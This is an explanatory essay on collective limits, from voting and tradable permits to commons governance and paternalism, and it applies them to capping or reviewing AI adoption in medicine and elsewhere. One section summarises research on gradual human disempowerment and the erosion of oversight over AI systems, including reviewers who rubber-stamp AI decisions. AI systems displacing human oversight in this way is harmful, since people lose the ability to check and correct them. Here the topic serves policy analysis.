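Even a government that knew the right total might not choose it. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock assumed that voters and politicians pursue their own interests, as shoppers and firms do. They argue in the chapter *The Range and Extent of Collective Action* that majority voting leads governments to do too much of whatever they do, because the winning side gets the benefits and the losers pay part of the cost.

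Suppose 100 farmers each have a side road, to adapt one of the book's examples. Repairing a road costs $100 and is worth $60 to its owner, so no farmer would pay for it alone. But 51 farmers can vote to repair their own roads and tax all 100 farmers $51 each to pay for it. Each member of the majority gains $9, the other 49 farmers lose $51 each, and the group as a whole loses $2,040.

The useless cap of 200 stoves won its vote for the same reason. The 520 households in favour gained about $2,304 in total, and the 480 against lost the same amount, so compensating the losers would have used up the winners' entire gain. With the cap of 600, the winners gain about $2,176 and the losers lose $576, so the winners could pay full compensation and still be $1,600 better off. Requiring compensation would therefore distinguish the good cap from the useless one, which a simple vote did not.

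A government could go further and require everyone to agree. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* explains why this rarely works. If every household must consent, each can hold out for a larger payment, and people exaggerate their losses. Agreement is much easier if a few households can refuse without blocking it, because one that asks too much can be left out. Some American towns used a rule of this kind for zoning variances, allowing the owners of a fifth of the nearby property to block one.

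The same chapter contains an argument almost directly opposed to Kahn's. Buyers in a competitive market seldom haggle, because each purchase is small and the seller has other customers. Combining the purchases into one large decision gives everyone a reason to haggle. Kahn objected that buyers making separate purchases ignore the total, but Buchanan and Tullock argue that keeping purchases separate reduces the time and effort needed to reach agreement.

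Buchanan and Tullock insisted on comparing arrangements that could exist. A town should compare the cap its council would probably pass with the smoke it has now, not with a perfect cap or a perfect market. They did not conclude that governments should leave everything to markets, because private decisions can also harm other people.

Minorities can impose losses too. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few firms with a lot at stake organize more easily than millions of people who each have little at stake. This helps explain why European manufacturers have kept so many free carbon allowances.

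### Leaving the division to local knowledge

Tradable caps largely meet Hayek's objection because the town sets only the total. Households, which know whether they need a stove, distribute the permits by buying and selling them.

Trading also gives the town some of the information it lacked. Under a cap of 200, a permit would sell for about $16 a year. If the town correctly estimates the harm from a stove at $8, it can tell from the permit price that the cap is too low.

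But suppose the town chose 200 because it wrongly estimated the harm at $16. The permit price would then match that estimate, so the town couldn't detect its mistake from the market. It can learn from permit prices what stoves are worth to their owners, but it needs air monitors and doctors to learn about the harm. Hayek was willing to leave this kind of scientific knowledge to experts, but experts can be badly wrong, as they were about northern cod.

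### Users who set their own limits

The people who use a resource may know more about it than experts or officials. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of users who had set their own limits.

One was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people, which the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Families owned their fields separately but shared the summer pasture. Each family gained from sending up another cow, but too many cows would ruin the grass. A rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the pasture than they could feed through the winter.

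The rule limited the herd without anyone estimating how many cows the pasture could support. A family with enough hay for four cows could send four up to the pasture, and could not buy in extra animals for the summer. Neighbours could see roughly how much hay a family had. The village also counted the cows when they went up, because the count determined each family's share of the cheese. An official fined rule-breakers and kept half of each fine. The cattle owners themselves voted on the rules.

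Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted with others that had failed, and found eight features that the successful ones tended to share. She called them design principles:

- People know who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to them.
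- Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
- Users have a quick, cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government lets users organize themselves.
- In a large system, small groups manage their own parts within larger bodies.

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and found that the principles were well supported. But the principles describe conditions under which groups tend to succeed, and a group that adopts them could still choose the wrong limit. The winter rule, for example, would have failed in a village with plenty of hay and a small pasture.

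Ostrom also describes failures, such as the fishery at Mawelle, in Sri Lanka. Fishers there had a good rule for allocation: they took turns casting large nets from the beach, and they kept to the order. But they could not effectively cap the number of nets, so as people added more, each net got fewer turns and earned less.

A local limit can also hurt outsiders. In Törbel, a village law of 1483 barred outsiders who bought land there from using the common pasture. As with England's green belt, some of the people harmed had no say. Local control also works best when most of the harm stays local. Villagers can watch each other's cows, but they cannot stop a power station in another country from emitting carbon dioxide. For larger problems, Ostrom proposed nesting small groups within bigger ones, which still requires somebody at the top to agree on the total.

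### Correcting a wrong total

Regular reviews let a government use Lindblom's method to set the cap. A town that started with 200 stoves and saw permits selling for $16 could issue 100 more each year until the price fell to $8. It would reach 600 after four years without knowing the right number in advance. Its net gain would rise from $2,000 to $2,700, $3,200, $3,500 and then $3,600.

This works only if the town measures the harm correctly and a few bad years do no permanent damage. A fish stock, for example, may not survive them. Reviews can also come late, as the EU's did with its surplus carbon allowances.

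Voters can also reject the right total after a review has found it. Suppose the town proposes going straight from 200 stoves to 600. The 400 households that would get a stove are in favour. The other 600, including the 200 that already have one, would get only more smoke, which would cost them $3.20 a year each. They would defeat the proposal by 600 to 400, although it would leave the town as a whole $1,600 a year better off. Smaller steps would lose by wider margins. A proposal for 100 more stoves, for example, would lose by 900 to 100.

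The town could solve this by charging each new owner $4.80 a year and dividing the money among the other 600 households. That would raise $1,920, exactly enough to cover their losses, and nobody would be worse off. But the council would have to arrange the payment before the vote, and households would have to trust it to keep paying.

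## Is a collective limit paternalistic?

A town that finds the right number of stoves still has to stop some households from installing one. Some such limits are paternalistic, as critics often say, but others give people something they already want and cannot get by acting separately.

### Mill's nine-hour day

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought governments should usually let people judge their own interests. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he made an exception for cases where people can act on their judgement only by acting together.

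He imagined factory workers who worked ten hours a day but would earn as much, or nearly as much, if they all worked nine. Suppose a day's pay is $10 either way, and each worker values a free hour at 80 cents. If everyone works nine hours, hourly pay rises from $1 to about $1.11. The table shows what a day is worth to one worker, counting the free hour.

| | Others work ten hours | Others work nine hours |
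|---|---|---|
| This worker works ten | $10.00 | $11.11 |
| This worker works nine | $9.80 | $10.80 |

Each worker does better by working ten hours, whatever the others do. They therefore all end up with $10.00, although they would all prefer the $10.80 they could have if they all stopped early. Mill wrote that people in this position need a law "to give effect to" their judgement, not to overrule it.

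He did not recommend a nine-hour law. He would have preferred a custom of short days that anyone was free to break, but he expected so many workers to break it that the rest would have to follow. He also said that whether shorter hours would pay as well was a question of fact. If employers cut the day's pay to $9, the law would leave each worker with $9.80, which is worse than before.

### Hockey helmets and motorcycle helmets

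In 1969 a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green, a Boston player. Professional players still went without helmets, out of vanity, fear of ridicule, or a belief that helmets would put them at a disadvantage. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1973) quotes a player who told Newsweek that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the others did. The player said "nobody would mind" if the league required helmets.

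A rule can also change what wearing a helmet suggests about a player. Schelling points out that a hockey player who chooses to wear one may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

According to the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. Schelling's own evidence was weaker: a remark by another Boston player, Don Awrey, who told Newsweek that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said. Schelling noted that television viewers could see he had not.

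In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines the term roughly as interfering with people's liberty for reasons that refer only to their own welfare, happiness or values. His first example is a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets. A motorcyclist who wants a helmet can wear one without falling behind other riders, so the law mainly affects riders who would rather not wear one. A hockey player who wants a helmet may worry about giving opponents an advantage, and a rule for everyone removes that worry.

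Dworkin uses Mill's argument to show that a legal limit on working hours need not be paternalistic. He adds that some supporters of the limit may still have paternalistic motives, since most laws have several justifications. A useful test is whether the case for a limit still works without the claim that its supporters know what is good for its opponents.

The test is harder to apply when a law restricts one group to protect another. Dworkin compares a ban on making cigarettes with a ban on releasing pollution. Smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking, but a factory's neighbours cannot avoid its pollution. He calls the cigarette ban "impure" paternalism, because it restricts manufacturers to protect customers from their own choices. By this reasoning, a cap on wood stoves is not paternalistic, because it protects the stove owners' neighbours. Illinois's ban on AI therapy is at least partly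 paternalistic, because it protects clients who choose the service.

### What students would pay to leave social media together

The experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues on TikTok and Instagram measured how far people's separate choices differ from what they want as a group. In the summer of 2023 they asked American college students three questions about giving up a platform for four weeks:

1. How much would you need to be paid to leave alone?
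2. How much would you need if all the other participants at your university had also been asked to leave, for money?
3. Would you rather that all the participants, including you, left together or stayed, and how much is that worth to you?

The students had a reason to answer honestly. In the first question, for example, a computer would draw a random offer, and a student chosen for the study would get it only if it at least matched the price they had named. Asking for too much could lose them a deal they wanted. In the third question, the researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for leaving, so a student did not have to worry about making them worse off.

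| Average answer from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would therefore be $55 worse off if they left alone, but $24 better off if everyone left. The $79 difference is the cost of being left out while other students stay, and for Instagram it is $53. The authors' June 2026 policy brief gives the same figures, but a 2023 draft put the amounts in the last row at $28 and $10.

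As a check, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which should not make non-users feel left out. Users still wanted to keep the apps, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them. But users also valued the apps less when the question was about everyone leaving. Some of the fall in value for social media may reflect a general dislike of phones or big technology companies, although the fall was significantly larger for Instagram than for maps.

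The first of the study's two larger weaknesses is that nobody had to live with the result. The mass departure never took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. Students in the Instagram survey had put the chance of recruiting that many at about 45 percent on average, so they took the possibility fairly seriously.

The other weakness is that only 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Of those, 57 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39 percent of those who declined. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 percent, which is less than a majority.

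Researchers could ask the same questions about AI. For example, a university could ask students how much they would need to be paid to write a term's essays without AI, first if only they gave it up and then if the whole class did. If they would want a lot of money to stop alone but would pay for everyone to stop, they are probably using AI largely to keep up with one another. If they would want a lot of money in both cases, a shared limit would take away something they value.

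### People who never wanted the limit

Mill's argument is weakest for people who disagree with the rest of the group. Suppose cutting the workday from ten hours to nine lowers daily pay by 50 cents, to $9.50. A worker who values the free hour at 80 cents still gains 30 cents, but one who values it at 20 cents loses 30 cents.

The law does overrule the second worker's judgement. Dworkin's later definition of paternalism, quoted in the course handout *Paternalism* (2012), covers interference against people's will on the grounds that they will be better off. The nine-hour law goes against this worker's will, but on the grounds that the other workers will be better off. It is therefore coercion for the benefit of others, and its supporters have to show that the benefit is large enough to justify it.

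Agreement within a group is not enough either. Schelling warned that people who solve their problem by acting together may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or companies organizing a monopoly.

In the social media results, 40 percent of TikTok users and 54 percent of Instagram users chose to keep the platform running when no money was involved. A vote among these Instagram users would have kept it, even though the average user would have paid $6 to remove it. The average favored removal because those who wanted the platform gone felt more strongly. A vote and a comparison of gains and losses can lead to opposite decisions, as they did for some of the stove caps.

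### Whether people would vote the same way later

The students' answers also depended on the question. While 60 percent of TikTok users wanted everyone at their university to leave TikTok for four weeks, only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46 percent wanted the four-week break and 57 percent preferred a world without the platform. Support for a temporary break on one campus is therefore not good evidence of support for abolishing a platform, or vice versa.

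People also had different reasons for staying. Of the Instagram users who would prefer a world without it, 76 percent mentioned fear of missing out and 11 percent mentioned addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40 and 33 percent. A shared limit directly helps someone who stays because their friends do. Someone who cannot stop scrolling has a problem more like Ulysses's, and could benefit from a limit on their own phone even if nobody else had one.

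In a later study, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025), Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues report that more than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, almost 11 percent of the total, joined a group challenge to limit Instagram and TikTok to one hour a day for two weeks. This is better evidence of demand for a shared limit than a survey answer, though most students did not join.

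For every ten minutes the students cut from the two platforms, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. Earlier studies of people who gave up a platform individually found much less switching, between 9 and 41 percent of the time saved. The Chicago study had no randomized control group, and two of its authors own shares in Nomo, a company that encourages shared breaks from social media and supplied data for the study. Still, the result suggests that students may have wanted to escape these two apps more than to spend less time online.

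Tastes also change as people get used to a technology or a rule. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, when most players already wore them. Ten years earlier, players might have voted against the rule. Waiting probably made it easier to accept, but also left more players unprotected in the meantime.

### Keeping a limit light

These objections do not rule out collective limits, but they suggest several ways to make the limits less intrusive. The first is to get evidence that most of the people affected want the limit. They should be asked about the actual proposal and vote on it separately from other issues, unlike in a union ratification vote that combines AI rules with pay. Where possible, the evidence should also include what they would pay or give up for the limit.

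The limit should also leave people as free as possible within the total. Since 1938, US law has discouraged long working weeks without forbidding them by making employers pay most workers one and a half times their normal rate after 40 hours. In the nine-hour example, a tenth hour would cost the employer about $1.67 instead of $1.11. Employers would offer it less often, but a worker who wanted the money could still accept.

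Sometimes a government can relieve the pressure on people without limiting anyone's use. In their brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) note that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts and X blocks full threads. They suggest that regulators look at features that mainly make it worse to be a non-user. They doubt that broad bans for adults make sense, partly because many users value the platforms and older adults may care less about missing out.

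Dissenters also need a way out, and a limit can often work even if some people opt out. Schelling used the letter *k* for the smallest group whose members gain by holding back even if nobody else does. Suppose each of 100 students would lose $6 by leaving a platform, but every student gains 10 cents for each other student who leaves. The smallest group that gains has 62 members, because each loses $6 and gains $6.10 from the other 61. A pact of 80 leaves each member $1.90 better off, so the other 20 students can stay on the platform.

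An excused student gains $8, so others will want to be excused too. To limit exemptions, the group could charge $9.90 for each one, which is the total cost of one student's use to the other 99. A student who would lose $20 by leaving would buy an exemption, and one who would lose $6 would not. The hockey league limited exemptions by date instead. Players who had signed professional contracts before June 1979 could sign a waiver and play without a helmet, and the last of them, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997.

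A limit should expire or come up for review. Mill distrusted irreversible decisions that people make before they have any experience of the result. His concern applies to a vote for a permanent limit on a technology that people have barely used, and to a vote against a limit they have never tried.

Stockholm let residents try a congestion charge before they voted on it. From January to July 2006, the city tested a charge on cars entering and leaving the centre. Polls before the trial showed most residents against it. That September, after experiencing the streets with the charge and without it, a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and most voters there opposed the charge, which many of them would have to pay when they drove into the city.

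## Choosing what to cap or review as AI use spreads

Stockholm could count the cars entering its centre, so voters knew roughly what the congestion charge would reduce. The spread of AI is harder to put to a vote because no single number measures it. A legislature that wanted to limit or review total AI use would first have to decide what to count.

### When every adoption passes its own test

A clinic considering software to read scans will compare it with its staff on accuracy, speed and cost. It has no reason to ask how many people in the region will still be able to read a scan in ten years. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews such software for safety and effectiveness, and does not count the remaining human readers either. Each purchase can therefore be a good decision even if the purchases together leave too few people able to read scans.

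The total amount of AI use can also weaken oversight, because a manager who can check one AI system may be unable to check forty. It can weaken workers' bargaining power too, since a strike matters less to an employer whose machines keep working.

There is some evidence that skills fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before the centres introduced AI. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

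Surveys of AI use do not measure this kind of dependence, because a doctor who asks AI to tidy up a letter and one who can no longer read a scan without it both count as users. The US Census Bureau found that about 4 percent of businesses used AI in September 2023 and nearly 10 percent two years later. In the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only about 10 percent used it daily. The American Medical Association found that the share of doctors using AI rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024, and it has grown further since then.

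### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the broadest version of this concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power, as employers and officials replace them with AI in one role after another.

They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and also, less obviously, because institutions need people to do the work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 percent of US national output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. A government funded by taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably productive and cooperative. It would have less reason to do so if most of its revenue came from AI companies.

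Competition drives the change. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, so it must reduce its oversight or lose business. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it, which can create a shortage before AI can do the work. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025, and the shortage would have been much worse if medical schools had taken his advice.

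A government could tax AI profits and share the money out. But citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would depend less on them. People might end up rich but with little influence or, worse, unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

This is an argument about incentives, with no estimate of how likely the outcome is or when it might happen. It also depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role, since otherwise workers could move to the remaining jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The argument for limiting smaller losses, such as a region losing its ability to read scans, does not depend on that assumption.

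### A model of fading skills

In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, the economist Battu (2026) models how sensible use of AI could wear down people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He calls this ability adaptive capacity and measures it on a scale from 0 to 1. People maintain it through exploration, which means diagnosing problems, trying alternatives and correcting their own mistakes.

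In his main example, exploration is *s* = 0.85 − 0.6*a*, where *a* is the intensity of AI use, also from 0 to 1. Capacity *z* changes at the rate 4*sz*²(1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*)*z*. The first term is the skill people gain by exploring, and the second is the skill they lose through disuse. Squaring *z* makes skill hard to rebuild once most of it is gone, because few mentors and working routines are left.

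The table shows where capacity settles if it starts high.

| AI use | Exploration | Long-run capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0 |

Capacity falls gradually at first and then collapses. A survey showing that AI use had risen from 0.5 to 0.6 would give little sign of this change. Stopping AI use afterwards may not restore capacity, because with these numbers it recovers by itself only if it is still above about 0.05. That level is very low, so a society would have a long time to notice the decline before it became permanent.

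Battu also shows that users can adopt more AI than is good for society. They keep the immediate gains but undervalue a skilled population, which also benefits other people. In his illustration, the best level of AI use is about 0.47 for society and 1 for users. The gap is large partly because he assumes society values future capacity about 17 times as highly as users do. He chose the numbers to show the mechanism and did not fit them to data.

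The result also reverses if AI encourages exploration. A system that shows its diagnosis only after the doctor enters one could build the doctor's skill, while one that shows it immediately could erode that skill. A cap on all AI use would restrict both kinds of system.

### A model of unchecked work

People may check AI's work less even if their skills do not decline. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) treats the decision whether to check AI's work as a prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of problem Mill's factory workers faced over their hours.

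Suppose two analysts rely on each other's reports. Checking a report takes its author three hours, and if it goes unchecked, the other analyst loses five hours to its errors. Each analyst therefore loses three hours if both check and five if neither does. But an analyst who stops checking saves three hours whatever the other does, so both stop.

Hila thinks the habit can then become hard to reverse. Careful workers fall behind faster colleagues, and as more people delegate, errors spread and fewer people can spot them. He expects small groups to avoid this fairly easily by talking about it, and larger ones to need rules on disclosure, sources and audits. He also thinks a minority may keep checking.

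The paper is purely theoretical, and its pessimistic result depends on the assumption that quality eventually falls as more people delegate. If AI improves until an unchecked report takes up only two hours of the other analyst's time, the dilemma disappears, and neither analyst should spend three hours checking. A rule that required checking would then waste an hour per report, unless it also preserved a skill people would need later.

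### The cost of holding back

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI spreads much more slowly than it improves. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control.

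Slow adoption makes a limit less urgent, but it does not remove the problem. Landowners took 20 years to destroy almost half the marshes that Odum described. Slow adoption does allow time for a review, but that helps only if someone carries one out.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can allow time to shape a technology, but they object to preserving existing jobs and institutions for their own sake. As examples of the harm this does, they cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. In medicine, they would rather ask how to speed up drug trials than accept that slow trials will always hold back new drugs.

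Partial adoption can also be a trap. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who use AI to transcribe consultations. A doctor can save time on notes without changing anything else. But the clinic will see more patients only if enough doctors also reorganize their appointments, so that the booking system and support staff adapt too.

Suppose a doctor gains $3,000 a year by using the software only for notes. A doctor who also reorganizes the working day loses $2,000 overall if few colleagues do the same, but gains $6,000 if at least 60 percent do. Every doctor would prefer the $6,000, but none wants to go first. A cap that stopped adoption at 50 percent would make that gain impossible.

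Ercole recommends introducing such systems team by team and paying the early adopters. He would also put the doctors' share of the gains in a contract, because they may otherwise expect managers to keep the gains. His model assumes that full adoption is best for society, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular AI system should spread. He also treats forgetting old routines as helpful, because it makes the new system easier to keep. Battu sees forgetting how to work without AI as the harm. Both can be right about the same clinic, since it may run better while the software works but struggle when the software fails.

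### Five quantities to consider

A good quantity to cap or review is closely linked to the harm, easy to measure and hard to evade. Acting earlier is justified when the harm would be hard to undo.

| Quantity | Link to the harm | Measurement | Risk of displacement | Undoing the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weak for skill and oversight | Fairly easy | Moderate | Hard once a model is public |
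| Data-centre power | Strong for electricity use, weak for skill | Easy at the meter | High | Moderate |
| Decisions without human review | Strong for oversight | Hard | High | Easier if trained reviewers remain |
| Trained staff retained | Strong for skill | Easy for headcount, harder for ability | Moderate | Slow |
| Dependence on one supplier | Strong for outages | Moderate | Moderate | Slow and expensive |

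Legislators have done the most with training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Both thresholds trigger extra duties without limiting how much a company may train.

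Compute is a reasonable guide to which new models might be dangerous, and few companies can afford enough of it to cross these thresholds. But it is almost no guide to how widely people use a model. The training run is the same size whether one clinic uses the model or every clinic in the country does. Thresholds also go out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ calculations to train would take an eighth as many in three years. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold to account for such changes.

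Electricity use tracks the amount of AI in operation more closely, and a utility can meter it. A cap on data-centre power makes sense if the concern is the grid, water or carbon emissions. It is a poor way to protect skills, because a hospital can replace many readers with software that uses little power. Developers can also build elsewhere. After Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, many developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia.

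The number of decisions that no person reviews is much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. It is hard to decide what counts as a review. An official who approves 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may just click "yes".

Regulators could plant errors to test whether human reviewers catch AI's mistakes. Airport security services already insert false images of weapons to see whether screeners notice them. If an employer added 50 wrong recommendations to a month's work and reviewers caught only ten, it would have little reason to call the other decisions supervised. Some employers would still prefer a nominal review to a real one. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get round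 it, and expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps".

A floor on the number of trained staff protects skill more directly. An inspector can count staff from payroll records, but people who only approve AI's answers may lose their skills while keeping their job titles. The rule therefore also has to require regular practice and tests without AI. A floor is most useful where training takes years, because an employer that cuts too many people cannot quickly replace them.

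Dependence on one supplier is easy to miss, because two products with different names may run on the same AI model or in the same data centre. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals around the world cancelled appointments. Each customer had chosen a reputable product. EU banks and insurers must now keep registers of their technology contracts, which supervisors use to identify suppliers that many firms share. Health regulators could ask hospitals for similar registers.

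### Utah's count of patients

Utah is using a count to decide how closely doctors must supervise an AI system. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with mild or moderate acne. The system chooses from a list of approved treatments, using photos and health information from patients.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

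1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself, and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

The company's medical adviser says the second stage covers about the next 500 patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The stage would then end near the 600th patient, although some summaries put it at the 500th.

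These steps are triggers, but unlike a cap, they loosen supervision as the count rises. This makes sense for judging one product, because doctors learn more about it with each patient. But the count doesn't measure how well the product has performed, and the published descriptions give no maximum error rate for moving to the next stage.

A hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, and doctors notice every mistake, they have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one in the first stage. If it makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance is about 10 percent, rising to 45 percent by the 600th patient. A doctor who then sampled 50 prescriptions a week would find such a mistake about once every 20 weeks. This may be good enough for acne creams, but the stages would have to be much longer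 for drugs that can kill.

Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, they would disagree with up to four of the first 100. It would help to know whether the disagreements were about matters of taste or dangerous errors.

The state can at least see the total, because Nolla sends it monthly reports on the number of patients and their outcomes, according to KSL. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also prevents Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm. The agreement relaxes only the state rules it names, and only for the service Nolla proposed. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the agreement leaves open whether the system needs federal approval as a medical device.

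Utah's trigger applies to one company. If ten companies each passed 600 patients with a good record, supervision could loosen for all of them without anyone necessarily asking how many human prescribers the state still needed. A second trigger could start a wider state review once AI issued, say, a fifth of all new prescriptions. Doctors would still check each product less as its record improved.

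### Twenty clinics and one outage

The choice of what to cap or review affects the result. In a hypothetical region, 20 clinics have ten scan readers each, 200 in all. A clinic that adopts AI cuts its readers from ten to two. If the software fails everywhere at once, the region needs 100 readers to handle urgent scans by hand.

After twelve adoptions, 104 readers remain. The thirteenth leaves 96, and if all 20 clinics adopt, only 40 remain.

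Suppose the clinic with the most to gain saves $1 million a year by adopting, the next saves $950,000, and so on down to $50,000 for the last. An outage happens about once in ten years and does $50 million of damage if the region has too few readers, so the expected cost of a shortage is $5 million a year. The thirteenth clinic's adoption would leave the region short, but the clinic would save $400,000 and bear only a twentieth of the expected cost, or $250,000, so it adopts. The remaining clinics adopt too, since the region is already short and they add nothing to the expected cost.

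| Rule | Readers left | Clinics' savings | Expected outage cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40 | $10.5 million | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| Cap of 12, permits auctioned | 104 | $8.7 million | None | $8.7 million |
| Cap of 12, permits by lottery | 104 | $6.3 million | None | $6.3 million |
| Tradable duty to keep 100 readers | 100 | $8.9 million | None | $8.9 million |

A cap of twelve adopters is easy to understand, but it limits the number of clinics using AI, while outages depend on the number of readers. If each of the twelve adopters later cut from two readers to one, the region would have 92 readers without any clinic breaking the rule. A clinic might also get AI in a routine scanner update and not consider itself an adopter.

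Under the tradable duty, each clinic must provide five readers, either by employing them or by paying another clinic to keep them. A clinic with ten readers can sell five places, and an adopter with two must buy three. The twelve clinics keenest to adopt AI do so fully and buy a total of 36 places. Seven clinics keep all their readers and sell 35. The thirteenth-keenest clinic sells the last place by keeping six readers and using AI for part of its work, which in this example gives it half the savings of full adoption.

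The price settles at about $50,000 a year for each place, because the thirteenth clinic saves $400,000 by letting eight readers go, or $50,000 per reader. The clinic with the least to gain from AI would save only $50,000 by adopting it, but earns $250,000 by keeping its readers available. It is selling assurance that they will be there if needed, a kind of assurance nobody could buy from the Ithaca railway. American electricity markets similarly pay power stations to be ready for peak demand.

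The duty still covers only the number of readers, not their skill. If the 24 readers at the twelve adopting clinics get so out of practice that they work at half speed, they do the work of 12, and the region has the equivalent of 88 readers. The clinics would need to give them regular sessions without AI, or the duty would have to require more readers.

A second supplier would help as well. Suppose all 20 clinics adopted AI, but ten used one company's software and ten another's. If one failed, the region would need about 50 readers and have 40, as long as the unaffected clinics lent their readers. That is a shortfall of ten instead of 60. But the benefit would disappear if both companies relied on the same data centre.

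A review at the tenth adoption is the lightest of the three rules because it forbids nothing. It begins when 120 readers are left, and officials can use it to check whether the region needs 100 during an outage. If 60 would be enough, 17 clinics could safely adopt, and a permanent cap of twelve would waste $1.5 million a year. If the region needs 120, a cap of twelve would allow too many adoptions.

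Whether the review finishes in time depends on how fast clinics adopt. If the review takes six months and one clinic adopts every three months, it ends just as the twelfth clinic adopts, with 104 readers left. If one clinic adopts every month, 16 have adopted by the time it ends, and only 72 readers are left. To finish by the twelfth adoption at that pace, the region would have to start the review at the sixth or pause new adoptions until the review ended. The Hollywood actors' contract doesn't set a number of adoptions that triggers a review.

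### Who could decide and enforce each rule

If one hospital group owned all 20 clinics, it would bear all the losses from an outage, and its board could set the limit itself. Separate owners would find it harder to agree on one. They might also break competition law by jointly promising not to adopt a cheaper method, unless a government authorized and supervised the agreement.

A state legislature could create the cap and have its health department issue the permits. Enforcement would be fairly simple if software companies had to report their customers, because the department would not rely only on what clinics called AI. The legislature would also have to decide whether to auction the permits, which in this example matters almost as much as having a cap.

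The tradable duty needs a more capable regulator, which would have to record who had paid whom, check payrolls and test how well readers work without AI. As with emissions allowances, the fine for each missing reader would have to exceed the $50,000 price of a place. California's health department already enforces minimum numbers of nurses per patient, although hospitals cannot trade those obligations. A union could also negotiate a staffing minimum, as dockworkers have for crane operators, but it would cover only the clinics that signed the agreement.

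A health department could run the review with little more than a register of adoptions. The legislature would have to give it the power to pause further adoptions, and someone would have to respond to its findings by a fixed date. A legislature that is unsure how many readers the region needs could start with the register and a pause at the tenth adoption, since it could easily drop both if 60 readers proved enough.
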